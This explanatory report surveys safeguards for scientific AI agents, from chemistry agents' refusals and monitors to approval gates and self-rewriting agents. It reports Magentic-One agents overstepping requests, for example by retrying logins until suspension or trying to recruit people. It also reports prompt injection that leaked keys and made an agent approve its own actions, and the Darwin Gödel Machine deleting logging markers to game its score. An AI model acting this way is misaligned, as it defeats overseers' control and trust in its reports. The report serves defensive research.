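The experiment covers one domain and models from one company. Fifty similar requests are enough to reveal a jump from 2% to 72%, but not to rank agents that differ by a few points. The researchers ran the adaptive attack only once per combination because of its cost, so it is unknown how much those figures would vary. Even the simpler tests could give unstable results. In three runs with the known rewording, DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 had success rates of 50%, 30% and 26%.

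Using the same judges for the models and the agents makes the comparison fairer, but the judges may have reacted differently to the agents' longer or more technical answers. Having chemists check a sample would help. To cause harm in a laboratory, a person would also need materials, equipment and a procedure that works. The results show that the agents were more willing to help, but they are much weaker evidence of how useful that help would have been.

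*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) partly fills one of these gaps by measuring actions. It gave other models the same harmful requests in a chat and with tools enabled. Of the requests each model refused in the chat, between 11% and 54%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call when tools were enabled. Changing the system prompt altered the size of this difference between chat and tool use but did not eliminate it. The test still does not measure physical harm, but its results make it less likely that the problem is limited to chemistry questions or to the five harnesses.

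### What a provider's safeguards can still do

A provider's filter might catch some requests that the model inside an agent would answer. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests this with 61 routine biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard, across 16 combinations of model and harness. The systems refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks but only 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, most refusals came from the provider's filter. The filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%.

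This is probably because the filters react to words. Routine tasks often contained terms such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning signs. This biases the comparison somewhat against the filters, but a malicious user would avoid those words too. If filters keep blocking a biologist's legitimate work, the biologist also has a reason to switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

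Agents did slightly better when asked only to judge whether to accept a task. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused about 15% to 20% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to perform them. LatchBio calls these estimates preliminary because the filters left few decisions to the models. A developer could have the harness request such a judgement before any work starts, though the benchmark did not test the two steps together. The developers of SafeScientist, another research agent, have added their own checks.

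The provider's safeguards are still worth having because they stop some requests, but a developer cannot cite the provider's safety tests as evidence that the agent is safe. Lee and colleagues recommend testing the complete agent, comparing it with the base model, and repeating the tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or control software change. Setting a maximum acceptable attack success rate before seeing the results would also be sensible. None of this replaces isolation, which also protects against accidents.

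Such tests may not cover the models that Biomni's users run. The examples in its README mostly use Anthropic's Claude models, which Lee and colleagues did not test. Users can switch to several other providers or to a model on their own server, including Biomni-R0, which the Stanford team trained from an open model. A model on the user's own server has no provider's filter. The developers could list the models they have tested and make the harness start only with those unless the user changes a setting. A careless user would then at least learn that the earlier results no longer apply.

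## ChemCrow, Coscientist and SafeScientist: built-in checks and withheld code

Developers who do not want to rely on the underlying model to refuse harmful requests can add their own checks to an agent or withhold parts of it from the public. ChemCrow and Coscientist, two chemistry agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, are early examples of these two approaches. SafeScientist (2025) and SciTrace (2026) have many more checks than ChemCrow. Anyone who has an agent's code can delete its checks, but the checks can still prevent some accidents. Withholding code makes an agent harder to misuse, but also harder for other scientists to test.

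### ChemCrow's checks on molecules

ChemCrow plans chemical syntheses and can run them on a robot. Researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, the University of Rochester and IBM Research built it by connecting GPT-4 to 18 tools for tasks such as searching the literature and predicting reactions. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), they report that the agent made an insect repellent and three catalysts on RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory.

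Two of the tools are safety checks. ChemCrow calls them automatically when a user asks how to make a molecule:

- **Controlled chemicals:** The tool looks for the molecule on two sets of lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. One comes from the organisation that oversees the treaty banning such weapons, and the other from the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls. If the molecule is listed, the agent stops immediately. If not, the tool measures how closely its structure resembles the listed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives a warning above 0.35.
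- **Explosives:** The tool looks up the molecule's hazard rating in PubChem, a public database, and returns a warning or an error if the rating is "Explosive".

Another tool summarises the risks of handling a substance. If the database has no entry, GPT-4 may supply the missing information but must say that it did. ChemCrow also asks the user for permission before the robot starts.

A lookup is more predictable than a model's judgement because it does not depend on the model recognising a danger. But Bran and colleagues describe their safety rules as a mixture of hard-coded and prompted ones, so some of the protection still depends on the model following instructions. The lookup's lists also cover chemical weapons but not illegal drugs, and the tool checks the requested molecule rather than everything the reaction might produce. *Risks of AI scientists* (2025) points out that an agent can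 follow every step of a procedure correctly and still generate a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected.

ChemCrow's makers considered more extensive safeguards "not currently essential" because its risks resemble those of using its open tools separately. They would reconsider if a new tool added notable risks. The comparison is reasonable for experts, who could already have combined the tools, but less convincing for non-experts, since the makers also present ChemCrow as a way to lower the barrier for them.

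It is also unclear how much of this protection the public release includes. In the preprint, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) announce an open-source version with the main agent and 12 of the 18 tools, but they don't list the 12. Some of the original tools use proprietary software, which may explain why the other six were left out. Anyone who installs the open version should test whether it stops at a listed chemical before relying on that check.

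### Coscientist's code and the wait for regulation

Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, has a GPT-4 planner with commands to search the web, run Python code, read equipment documentation and carry out experiments. By design, it runs the Python code in an isolated container rather than just advising users to do so. The agent planned two well-known types of reaction and ran them on a liquid-handling robot, although people had to move the plates.

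*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes an early misuse test in which the team asked the agent to make controlled drugs and known chemical weapons. The team did not carry out any of the syntheses. For four of the 11 prompts, the agent provided a synthesis and tried to look up how to run it. It refused the other seven, but five of those only after it had found more information about the substance through a web search. Boiko and colleagues considered the refusals that followed a search easy to manipulate, and expected the agent to be worse at recognising unfamiliar compounds.

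The model failed on four of the eleven prompts, which shows that its refusals were unreliable, though the sample is too small to estimate a failure rate. A lookup like ChemCrow's, extended to controlled drugs, could have caught listed substances even when the model did not refuse.

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues published their main article, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, in *Nature* in December 2023 but withheld much of Coscientist. They write that they will fully release the data, code and prompts only after the United States has developed regulations for AI and its scientific applications. Peer reviewers could use a web application to verify the claims. The public got examples of the experiments and a simpler implementation, which the team warns may not produce the same results.

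This condition names no law, authority or date, and the team can do little to bring it about. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on releasing advanced models, shows how uncertain the wait could be. President Trump rescinded an executive order on AI safety standards in January 2025, and in July the authors found no enforceable US framework specifically for models with downloadable weights.

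Two of the authors also had a commercial interest. The Bradford Era's *Coscientist uses artificial intelligence to enhance chemistry research* (2023) reported that they were building a startup to commercialise the technology. Their safety concerns may still have been sincere, but people who might profit from unpublished code should not be the only ones to decide when it is safe to publish.

### SafeScientist's four checks

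SafeScientist covers the whole process from a request to a finished paper. Its makers, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, built it on an existing research agent called Tiny Scientist, with GPT-4o as the default model. Several agents playing different experts discuss the request for up to three rounds and settle on an idea. The system then searches the literature, uses simulated scientific tools and writes a paper. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, describe a check at each of four points:

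- **The prompt:** Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, assesses what the request means. A second checker, SafeChecker, looks for known tricks and 17 categories of risk, and returns pass, warning or reject. The system refuses the request if either checker flags it, though a warning is meant to let risky but worthwhile research continue.
- **The discussion:** A monitoring agent follows the conversation and intervenes if another agent steers it towards harm.
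- **Tool use:** A detector that has safety rules for each instrument looks for dangerous settings.
- **The paper:** An ethics reviewer compares the draft with the standards of leading AI conferences, and the system revises the draft before releasing it.

The team also made a benchmark, SciSafetyBench, with 240 risky research tasks. The tasks span six scientific fields, with ten per field for each of four kinds of risk: openly malicious requests, concealed malicious requests, unintended harm, and inherently hazardous work. Another 120 tasks test the use of 30 laboratory instruments, represented as functions with settings such as temperature. Language models helped draft the tasks, and human experts reviewed them.

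### What the refusals do to SafeScientist's scores

In the main comparison, Zhu and colleagues gave 20 random biology tasks to SafeScientist, to another open research agent called Agent Laboratory, and to a simplified stand-in for The AI Scientist. They tested only the literature review and writing, not the experiments. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5.

| System | Tasks refused | Papers written | Safety | Overall quality |
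|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (stand-in) | 0 | 20 | 2.45 | 3.20 |
| Agent Laboratory | 3 | 17 | 2.45 | 3.18 |
| SafeScientist without its prompt monitor | 0 | 20 | 3.30 | 3.40 |
| SafeScientist with SafeChecker | 18 | 2 | 4.83 | 3.50 |

Every refusal received the top safety score of 5 and did not count towards quality. The average safety score of the two papers that SafeScientist wrote with SafeChecker on was therefore:

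(20 × 4.83 − 18 × 5) / 2 ≈ 3.3

This is about the same as the score without the prompt monitor. SafeChecker raised the average by refusing tasks rather than by making the remaining papers safer.

The 35% safety improvement that Zhu and colleagues report matches the version without the prompt monitor, which scored 3.30 against 2.45. This comparison is also more informative because that version wrote all 20 papers. It scored higher than the stand-in for The AI Scientist on every measure of quality, though slightly below Agent Laboratory on clarity and presentation. The checks after the prompt stage therefore seem to do little to lower quality, at least as rated by GPT-4o.

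The same cannot be said of the full system, whose quality score depends on two papers. Its main drawback is that it refused to write 18 papers. Many of those refusals may have been right, but half of the benchmark's tasks involve no harmful intent. The benchmark also contains no ordinary, harmless research, so it cannot show how often SafeScientist would refuse a legitimate user. Refusing legitimate users is a real concern, since the providers' filters in BioSecBench-Refusal blocked many routine biology tasks.

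The test of the prompt monitor has the same gap. The researchers submitted the risky requests in their original form and in seven disguised forms. On average, GPT-4o alone rejected 30%, Llama Guard 59%, SafeChecker 66% and the two checkers together 79%. Against the most effective disguise, the combined monitor missed 46% of the requests. Either checker can veto a request, so combining them can only increase rejections, including any false alarms.

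The evidence for the other checks is mixed:

- **Discussion:** A defending agent seemed to help most when it worked with the agent that summarised the final idea. However, the caption of the results table calls every value a placeholder, so these numbers deserve little weight.
- **Tool use:** With well-meaning users, the monitor raised the share of safe tool calls from 43.3% to 50%. When another agent tried to talk the system into dangerous practices, it raised the share from 5.8% to 47.5%.
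- **Final paper:** The ethics reviewer raised the papers' ethics scores by 44.4% on average. But the team designed the scoring instructions along similar lines to the reviewer's, so part of the gain may only show that the two agree.

Using a language model as the judge is another weakness. When ChemCrow's developers used GPT-4 to grade chemistry answers, it tended to prefer fluent answers that human chemists found to be wrong. GPT-4o may be better at judging safety than GPT-4 was at judging chemistry, but human scores for a sample of the main comparison would have made the result more convincing.

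### Judging the whole sequence of steps

SafeScientist's checks work separately, so a warning about the research idea does not reach the check on tool use. A tool monitor that examines one call at a time can also approve several harmless-looking steps that are dangerous together. *SciTrace*, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute, describes an extension of SafeScientist that addresses both problems. The extension keeps a shared record of warnings throughout the run, with five levels from safe to block. Certain combinations, such as a warning about dual-use research and another about hazardous synthesis, raise the level further.

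Before each tool call, a language model reviews the call together with all the earlier ones. It decides whether the user's request is harmful (H, either 0 or 1), whether the calls form a dangerous sequence (C, either 0 or 1), and whether the new call is safe by itself (T, which is 0 for safe, 0.1 for uncertain and 0.2 for unsafe). The risk score is:

s = 0.4H + 0.4C + T

SciTrace blocks a call that scores above 0.5. From 0.4 to 0.5, it suggests a safer alternative, and below 0.4 the call goes ahead.

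In one example, the task was to design a faster clinical trial of an immune-suppressing drug for transplant patients. The agent searched the literature, modelled doses up to 500 mg and generated a protocol with only monthly monitoring and no drug-free periods. SafeScientist's monitor approved all three calls. SciTrace found a dangerous sequence and rated the last call as uncertain, which gave a score of 0.5. It changed the protocol to include weekly monitoring, drug-free periods, a maximum dose of 200 mg and ethics board review. The request was not malicious, so this is the sort of accident a built-in check should catch.

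The formula can miss other accidents. If a well-meaning user's agent chooses a dangerous setting in a single step, the call scores at most 0.2 and goes ahead, even though the model has rated it unsafe. SciTrace's separate check on the experiment plan might still catch the problem, but stopping any call that is rated unsafe on its own would be safer.

The researchers tested SciTrace on SciSafetyBench with four models from 2024. On average, the share of safe tool calls was 14.3 percentage points higher than with SafeScientist. They also found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist's monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace flagged 63 of these. It did worst in information science, where it flagged 9 of 14. In one task it missed, an agent combined an employee directory, publication records and salary bands into sensitive personal profiles, and SciTrace gave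 the sequence a score of 0.

In an ablation with Qwen2.5-72B, the sequence check accounted for most of the improvement in tool-call safety. The share of safe tool calls was 78.1% with SafeScientist alone, 79.2% with the shared record of warnings added, 89.7% with the sequence check added instead, and 92.5% with both. The shared record seems more useful against gradual persuasion. When a malicious agent joined the discussion, SciTrace's rejection rate averaged 65.2% across five strategies, compared with 39.1% for SafeScientist, and the researchers attribute the difference to the accumulated warnings.

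SciTrace achieves these gains but takes 37% to 44% longer to complete a run. It rejects 92% to 95% of the research tasks, and the benchmark cannot show how it would handle harmless ones. The GPT-4o judge's ratings correlated less closely with human ratings in physics and materials science (about 0.62) than in biology and chemistry (about 0.81).

The absolute rates also depend heavily on the set-up. SciTrace reports 76% to 81% safe tool calls for SafeScientist, whereas the SafeScientist paper reports 50% at best. The two systems' rates are therefore comparable only within the SciTrace study.

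### When users can delete the checks

Users can delete any of these checks from their own copies. In SafeScientist's main comparison, refusals fell from 18 of 20 tasks to none without the prompt monitor. Deleting a check is easier than removing an open model's safeguards because it requires no model training and little skill.

Users can also disable a safeguard by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning people can weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it to a new purpose, and that standard tests may not reveal the damage. A scientist could similarly disable an agent's safeguard by replacing one of its tools or copying only part of its code. Developers can reduce this risk by adding a test that fails when the safeguard stops working, and by preventing the agent from starting without it. A user could still remove both protections, but would have to do so deliberately.

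Defenders of built-in checks reply that they still prevent accidents and careless use if they are on by default. This is plausible for ChemCrow, which will stop a chemist who does not realise that a compound is a weapons precursor, with no configuration needed. But in SafeScientist, half of the tool calls with well-meaning users were still unsafe when the monitor was on. A default check does not replace training or supervision in a real laboratory.

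The monitor helped much more when somebody was misleading the agent. In that test, the attacker could influence what the agent read but could not edit its code. People who use an agent hosted by their university and strangers who plant instructions on a web page are in the same position. Built-in checks may therefore be most useful when the person running the agent is not the one trying to misuse it.

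The laboratory is the most obvious place to stop a malicious user who has a private copy of a chemistry agent. IBM gave ChemCrow's developers limited access to its robot, RoboRXN, only for the syntheses they reported. A person who deletes ChemCrow's list of forbidden chemicals still cannot start the robot without IBM's permission, and IBM could check requests against the same list on its own servers. Boiko and colleagues likewise considered fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines that users connect to remotely, because major cloud laboratories screen and monitor their customers' activity.

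A user with a private laboratory can avoid these controls by carrying out the agent's plan by hand. The remaining obstacles are mostly outside the software. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2023), which Campbell and Herington wrote with White, one of ChemCrow's makers, mentions long-standing restrictions on making or possessing certain compounds and their precursors. The model's provider is another obstacle, but tests of Biomni and ChemToolAgent showed that a model's refusals may fail inside an agent. None of these safeguards is reliable enough to make the others unnecessary.

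### The case for and against staged release

Unlike a built-in check, withholding code is a protection that outsiders cannot delete, because they do not have the code. Releasing code also cannot be undone, which is why Özcan and colleagues want the openness of advanced models to depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The same reasoning applies to agents that can operate laboratory equipment. Coscientist had complied with 4 of 11 dangerous requests, so its makers had good reason not to publish everything at once.

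How much withholding Coscientist's code protects the public depends on how easily others can build a similar agent. Boiko and colleagues write that people can reproduce their outcomes with existing frameworks for building agents. If so, withholding the code would only slightly delay a capable attacker. If rebuilding the agent is difficult, withholding the code protects the public more, but it also makes it harder for scientists to check the results. ChemCrow's makers published much of a comparable agent in the same year, so withholding Coscientist's code probably added only modest protection.

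Withholding code makes results harder to reproduce. Reviewers could try Coscientist through a web application, but other readers had to trust the reviewers or use a simpler version. Complete prompts and records are especially valuable for agents because the same request can lead to different answers. In five runs of one ChemCrow task, the tools predicted the correct products every time, but in two runs the model misread one of the products and explained the reaction incorrectly. A reader who sees only the final answer may not be able to tell whether the tool or the model made the mistake.

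Withholding an agent can also make its safety flaws harder to find. SciTrace's researchers could work directly on SafeScientist's pipeline, and they found the 80 dangerous sequences that its monitor had missed. Outsiders can test a withheld agent this way only if its makers give them access.

The first people given access are likely to be those the makers know or members of well-known institutions. This puts other researchers at a disadvantage, particularly in countries with few such institutions. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the code-hosting company GitHub that describes a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They say the report indirectly links this surge to open AI tools. Invitation-only access could exclude many of these contributors, including some who would have found faults.

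Developers can reduce these drawbacks by withholding less and saying in advance what would lead them to release the rest. For a chemistry agent, they could immediately publish the safety checks, the harmless test cases and the records of ordinary experiments, and withhold only the code that connects the agent to laboratory equipment and the records of dangerous requests. They could let any researcher apply for access under published criteria and have someone outside the team hear appeals. They could also set a date to review the decision, so that the code does not stay unavailable only because a hoped-for regulation never arrives.

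## Magentic-One and Magentic-UI: human approval before risky actions

ChemCrow's robot starts only after the user gives permission. Microsoft Research has applied the same idea to agents that browse the web, read files and run code. Its first prototype, Magentic-One (November 2024), worked without requesting approval, and in testing it took several actions nobody had requested. In its successor, Magentic-UI (2025), a person accepts the agent's plan and then approves any action that the software classifies as irreversible. This approval step did well in the developers' own tests, where isolation provided a second safeguard. Approval protects less when requests come too often, when users do not understand them, or when some of the agent's tools run without requesting approval.

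### What Magentic-One did in testing

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of five agents. An orchestrator writes a plan and gives instructions to the other four, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. If a user wants a survey of recent papers, for example, one agent downloads them and another extracts the relevant information. A task can take dozens of model calls and tens of minutes, so few users would watch every step.

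The developers ran all tasks in containers, used imitation websites for some of them, and monitored the logs. They still saw the agents attempt risky steps:

- A configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password.
- Some agents noticed that an imitation of Reddit was not the real site and set off for the real one. A network restriction blocked them.
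- Agents accepted cookie agreements and terms of service without involving a person, although they refused to solve CAPTCHAs.
- In a handful of cases, agents tried to recruit people by posting on social media or emailing the authors of textbooks. One drafted a freedom of information request to a government body.

The recruitment attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because a human observer stopped them. No attacker was involved, and each step was a plausible way to finish the task. A filter for harmful requests, like the one in SafeScientist, would probably have allowed all of these tasks.

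Fourney and colleagues recommend running agents with "maximum oversight" and strict least privilege, meaning only the access a task requires. They suggest tools that check for lookalike web addresses. They also want agents to distinguish actions that are easy to undo from those that are not, and to pause for human input before costly or irreversible ones.

### From recommendations to mechanisms

Magentic-UI builds several of these recommendations into the software. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe it as a prototype for studying human oversight, and anyone can change its open-source code.

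The user must accept a plan before the agents start work. The orchestrator asks about anything unclear, then writes a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit or ask it to replace. If the plan fails partway through, the user must also approve the new one. The developers found that agents sometimes do more in a step than its description implies, so accepting a plan does not mean the user has approved every action. The orchestrator can also search the web while drafting the plan, so a query may leave the computer before the user has accepted anything.

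Users can list the websites that the agent may visit without approval. For any other site, the interface shows the exact address, the page title and the reason for the visit, and waits for approval. The address is the most reliable of the three, because the site chooses its own title and the model writes the reason, which may be wrong if it is based on misleading web content.

The browser runs in a Docker container without the user's passwords or logged-in sessions, and the agent's code runs in a separate container. Any folder that the user shares with the agent is still exposed.

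### One action, from proposal to decision

The last mechanism, the action guard, decides when to ask the user about a single action. Suppose a chemist asks Magentic-UI to request a dataset available only through a web form. The browsing agent fills in the form and proposes to click "Submit".

Before the agent acts, the software checks how the developers have labelled that type of action. Uploading a file is labelled as always irreversible, so the user has to decide whether to allow it. Scrolling is labelled as never irreversible, so it goes ahead. Clicking a button is labelled as possibly irreversible, so a language model judges the proposed click.

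The judge receives the proposed action and the history of the run, and answers yes or no to whether a person must approve. Under its instructions, submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase all need approval, as does any action it is unsure about. If the judge answers yes, the chemist can approve the click, or reject it and then type a correction or take over the browser. If the judge wrongly answers no, the agent submits the form without asking the chemist.

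The judge's instructions are ambiguous in places. They require approval for code that creates files the user has not approved, but not for harmless code that creates files. Instructions planted on a web page might influence the judge too, because it reads the history of the run.

By default, the guard is on and users must accept the plan. Microsoft Research's 2025 announcement, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, adds that users can require approval for every action, including each click. The software can also approve everything automatically, a setting the developers used for benchmarks.

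### Tests with and without the safeguards

Mozannar and colleagues tested the default version on 24 attacks and risky requests of their own design, none of which succeeded. Some were direct requests for private files. Others used fake browser updates, excessive requests for account permissions, or hidden instructions in files and web pages.

| What happened with default settings | Scenarios |
|---|---|
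| The agent wrote a new plan and waited for approval | 15 |
| The agent ignored the planted instructions or left the suspicious site | 4 |
| The agent asked permission to read a private file, but the file was not in the sandbox | 3 |
| The agent printed the system's settings, which contained no secret keys | 1 |
| The software blocked the agent from opening its own control page | 1 |

In 15 scenarios, the test ended when the agent asked the user a question, so it did not measure whether a busy person would have answered correctly. Mozannar and colleagues argue that a wrong answer would have done little damage, since the containers held no sensitive files and the browser had no saved logins. This is plausible for the default version, but not if a user logs in to an email account through the agent's browser.

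The developers wrote the 24 attack scenarios, so the scenarios are not a random sample of realistic attacks. Even if they were, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12% (at 95% confidence). The tests date from spring 2025, and newer models and attacks may give different results.

The developers then disabled the safeguards in an experimental version running on GPT-4o. The model still resisted the fake updates and permission requests, but instructions planted in a web page got it to send out private access keys, create a lasting GitHub credential and search email for one-time login codes. The instructions also got the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, which shows that an approval gate is an enforced control only if the agent cannot reach the approve button.

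### How approval gates fail

Too many approval requests can make users careless. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium tickets, all at the same time. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. But participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, and two preferred more requests than strictly necessary. An hour is too short to show whether people stop reading the requests after several weeks.

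Occasional questions to a user can improve an agent's results enough to justify the interruption. On 162 tasks from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, the agent completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task. It asked this user for help in only 10% of the tasks. The simulated user also gave the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so part of the gain came from the user answering for the agent rather than guiding it. The experiment didn't test whether people make good decisions about risky actions.

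People may also approve what they do not understand. One participant noticed that the agent was not taking aquarium prices from the official website but trusted the answer anyway. Another said that code can be overwhelming for people without a computer science background. Such users cannot judge a script by looking at it, yet their approval may allow everything it does. A better approval request would list the files the script can change and the addresses it can contact, based on the sandbox's settings rather than the model's summary.

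LangChain's *approval modes* describes a coding agent that can require approval before it edits files, runs commands or makes web requests. Tools that only read files always run without asking. Reading changes nothing on the disk, but it can send confidential data to the model's provider without anyone's approval.

Defaults can also differ between tools in the same agent. On an Anthropic platform for building agents, built-in tools run without approval unless the developer changes the setting. External tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, need approval by default. Magentic-UI's labels create a similar weakness, because if a developer wrongly labels an action as never irreversible, it runs without a check by either the judge or the user.

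An agent may also have an approval setting that doesn't work reliably. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) studied 11 open-source agents, eight with configurable approval layers, and found gaps in how such agents enforce approval and in what their policies cover. Developers can test their own approval settings by having each tool attempt a harmless action that should require approval and confirming that nothing happens until a person agrees.

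### From Magentic-UI to MagenticLite

In May 2026 Microsoft Research released MagenticLite, a successor to Magentic-UI. Microsoft's *MagenticLite* repository now contains the new system under the MIT licence and keeps Magentic-UI on a separate branch. The 2025 test results may therefore not apply to the current version.

Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes an agent that runs on two small models, one for planning and code and one for the browser. The agent still pauses for approval at "critical points" in both browser and code actions. The browser and the code now run in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and usually isolates programs more strongly than a container does. The agent plans step by step, so the user may not have a complete plan to review at the start.

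The developers also changed when the agent asks for approval. They had trained an earlier browser model to pause before purchases, logins and irreversible submissions, but adjusted the new one, Fara1.5, so that these pauses no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. This should reduce unnecessary requests but may let some risky submissions through, and the announcement gives no figures for either. The pause before browser actions seems to depend on the model detecting the risk. If so, it is a weaker safeguard than Magentic-UI's rule that certain actions always need approval.

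According to a Microsoft Research post copied by the news aggregator traeai, both models now have open weights, so users can run them on their own hardware. This avoids a privacy problem in Magentic-UI, which sent browser screenshots to the model's provider. But it also removes the provider's safeguards, so safety depends more on the built-in gate and the virtual machine.

### What scientists want to check for themselves

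Approval gates are designed for actions that might do damage, but scientists also have other concerns about agents. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences about using agents in their own studies.

Several interviewees check AI answers against the original publications. They worry about subtle errors and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed.

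A gate can help with the last of these by requiring approval before the agent opens a confidential file. It cannot flag a paper that the agent never opened, because only actions trigger it. To find omissions, a scientist needs an execution trace with the search queries and results, and time to read it. Magentic-UI keeps such a history, but many people in its user study found long histories overwhelming.

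The interviewees also wanted to keep some of the work for themselves. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to teach to future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing. Ai2 recommends that scientists help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them. It proposes, for example, a coding test that checks both whether an agent's code works and whether the agent opens files it has no permission to use.

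Seventeen interviews can show which concerns scientists have and why, but not how common those concerns are. In a random sample of that size, a concern shared by 10% of scientists would have about an 83% chance of being mentioned at least once, but any percentage could be off by as much as 24 points. This sample was not random, because Ai2 recruited from a network it had built through earlier surveys, so people interested in AI may be overrepresented. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) adds that all 17 scientists work in the United States and that the interviews found no single limit on acceptable use.

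Larger studies suggest that the wish to check results is widespread. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found substantial demand for verifying AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request required greater expertise. The true rate of checking is probably higher, because a scientist who compares an answer with the original paper may leave no trace in the chat.

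## Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents: containing agents that rewrite their code

Magentic-UI's approval gate works only while the agent cannot change the software that asks for approval. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and Meta's HyperAgents (2026) are built to rewrite their own code repeatedly in search of a better score, so they may also rewrite any limit in that code. The limits have to sit outside the agent, usually in the container that runs it. Both teams ran their experiments in containers, but the container documented for HyperAgents leaves the network open and gives the agent access to the user's model keys. A container also does not stop an agent from cheating on its score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

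### How an agent rewrites itself

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. Each round has five steps:

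1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its past attempts and proposes one improvement, such as a tool that edits single lines instead of whole files.
3. The parent writes this change into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more, up to 200.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

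Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks.

A low score is not a reason to discard an agent, because later improvements sometimes build on a weak ancestor. It does make the agent less likely to become a parent. HyperAgents uses a similar rule, in which an agent's weight in the draw is:

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m)))

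Here α is the agent's score from 0 to 1, n is the number of working agents it has already produced, and m is the average of the three best scores. An agent that scores 0.2 below m has s ≈ 0.12, and one that scores exactly m has s = 0.5. Faking that 0.2 gain therefore roughly quadruples an agent's weight, and its descendants inherit the code that faked it.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

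Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with limited network access and a strict time limit. The agents could edit their own code but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers monitored the changes, recorded every version, and did not use the resulting agents on real software projects. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but they caught the system raising its score without doing the task.

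Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case that began with a fake log showing that all the unit tests had passed. When its context grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and its output as text without running anything. The fake log became part of the agent's context, so the agent went on as though it had tested its changes.

The researchers gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the job of stopping the model from imitating tool calls. The agent's program added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program detected an imitated call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could average up to 2 points, partly for not inventing anything and partly for using real tools.

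One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, in a line of versions that had tried measures such as deleting invented output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had been told not to change the markers, but it removed the code that wrote them, so the scoring program had nothing to detect.

The researchers had already hidden the scoring functions, because this cheating happened more often when the agent could see them. The agent could still cheat because the markers came from a file it could edit. Recording tool calls in a program outside the agent's container would be safer. The researchers found the deletion through the version history, but only after the fact. A cheat that raised the score by a few points might have attracted less attention than a perfect result.

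According to the paper's ethics statement, the released code will leave out components with elevated system access and will include default sandboxing, guardrails and clear documentation. The setup instructions in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository's README include installing Docker, which runs the containers, so sandboxing is part of the normal installation. The README's safety section only warns users that the system executes untrusted, model-written code that may behave destructively, and that they accept the risk by using it. It gives no advice on network access, memory or spending.

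### HyperAgents' paper and its documented container

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent follows a fixed procedure to look for its next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. One program contains both the part that does the task and the part that rewrites the program. The team tested it on coding, designing rewards for a simulated robot, grading mathematics, and predicting which papers a conference would accept. Accuracy on the last task rose from 0 to 71%, although the initial zero was partly due to answers in the wrong format.

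The agents also built themselves a memory that lasted across versions, without instructions to do so. An agent in a new container may therefore still act on old notes, so anyone reviewing a run needs to read those notes as well as the code.

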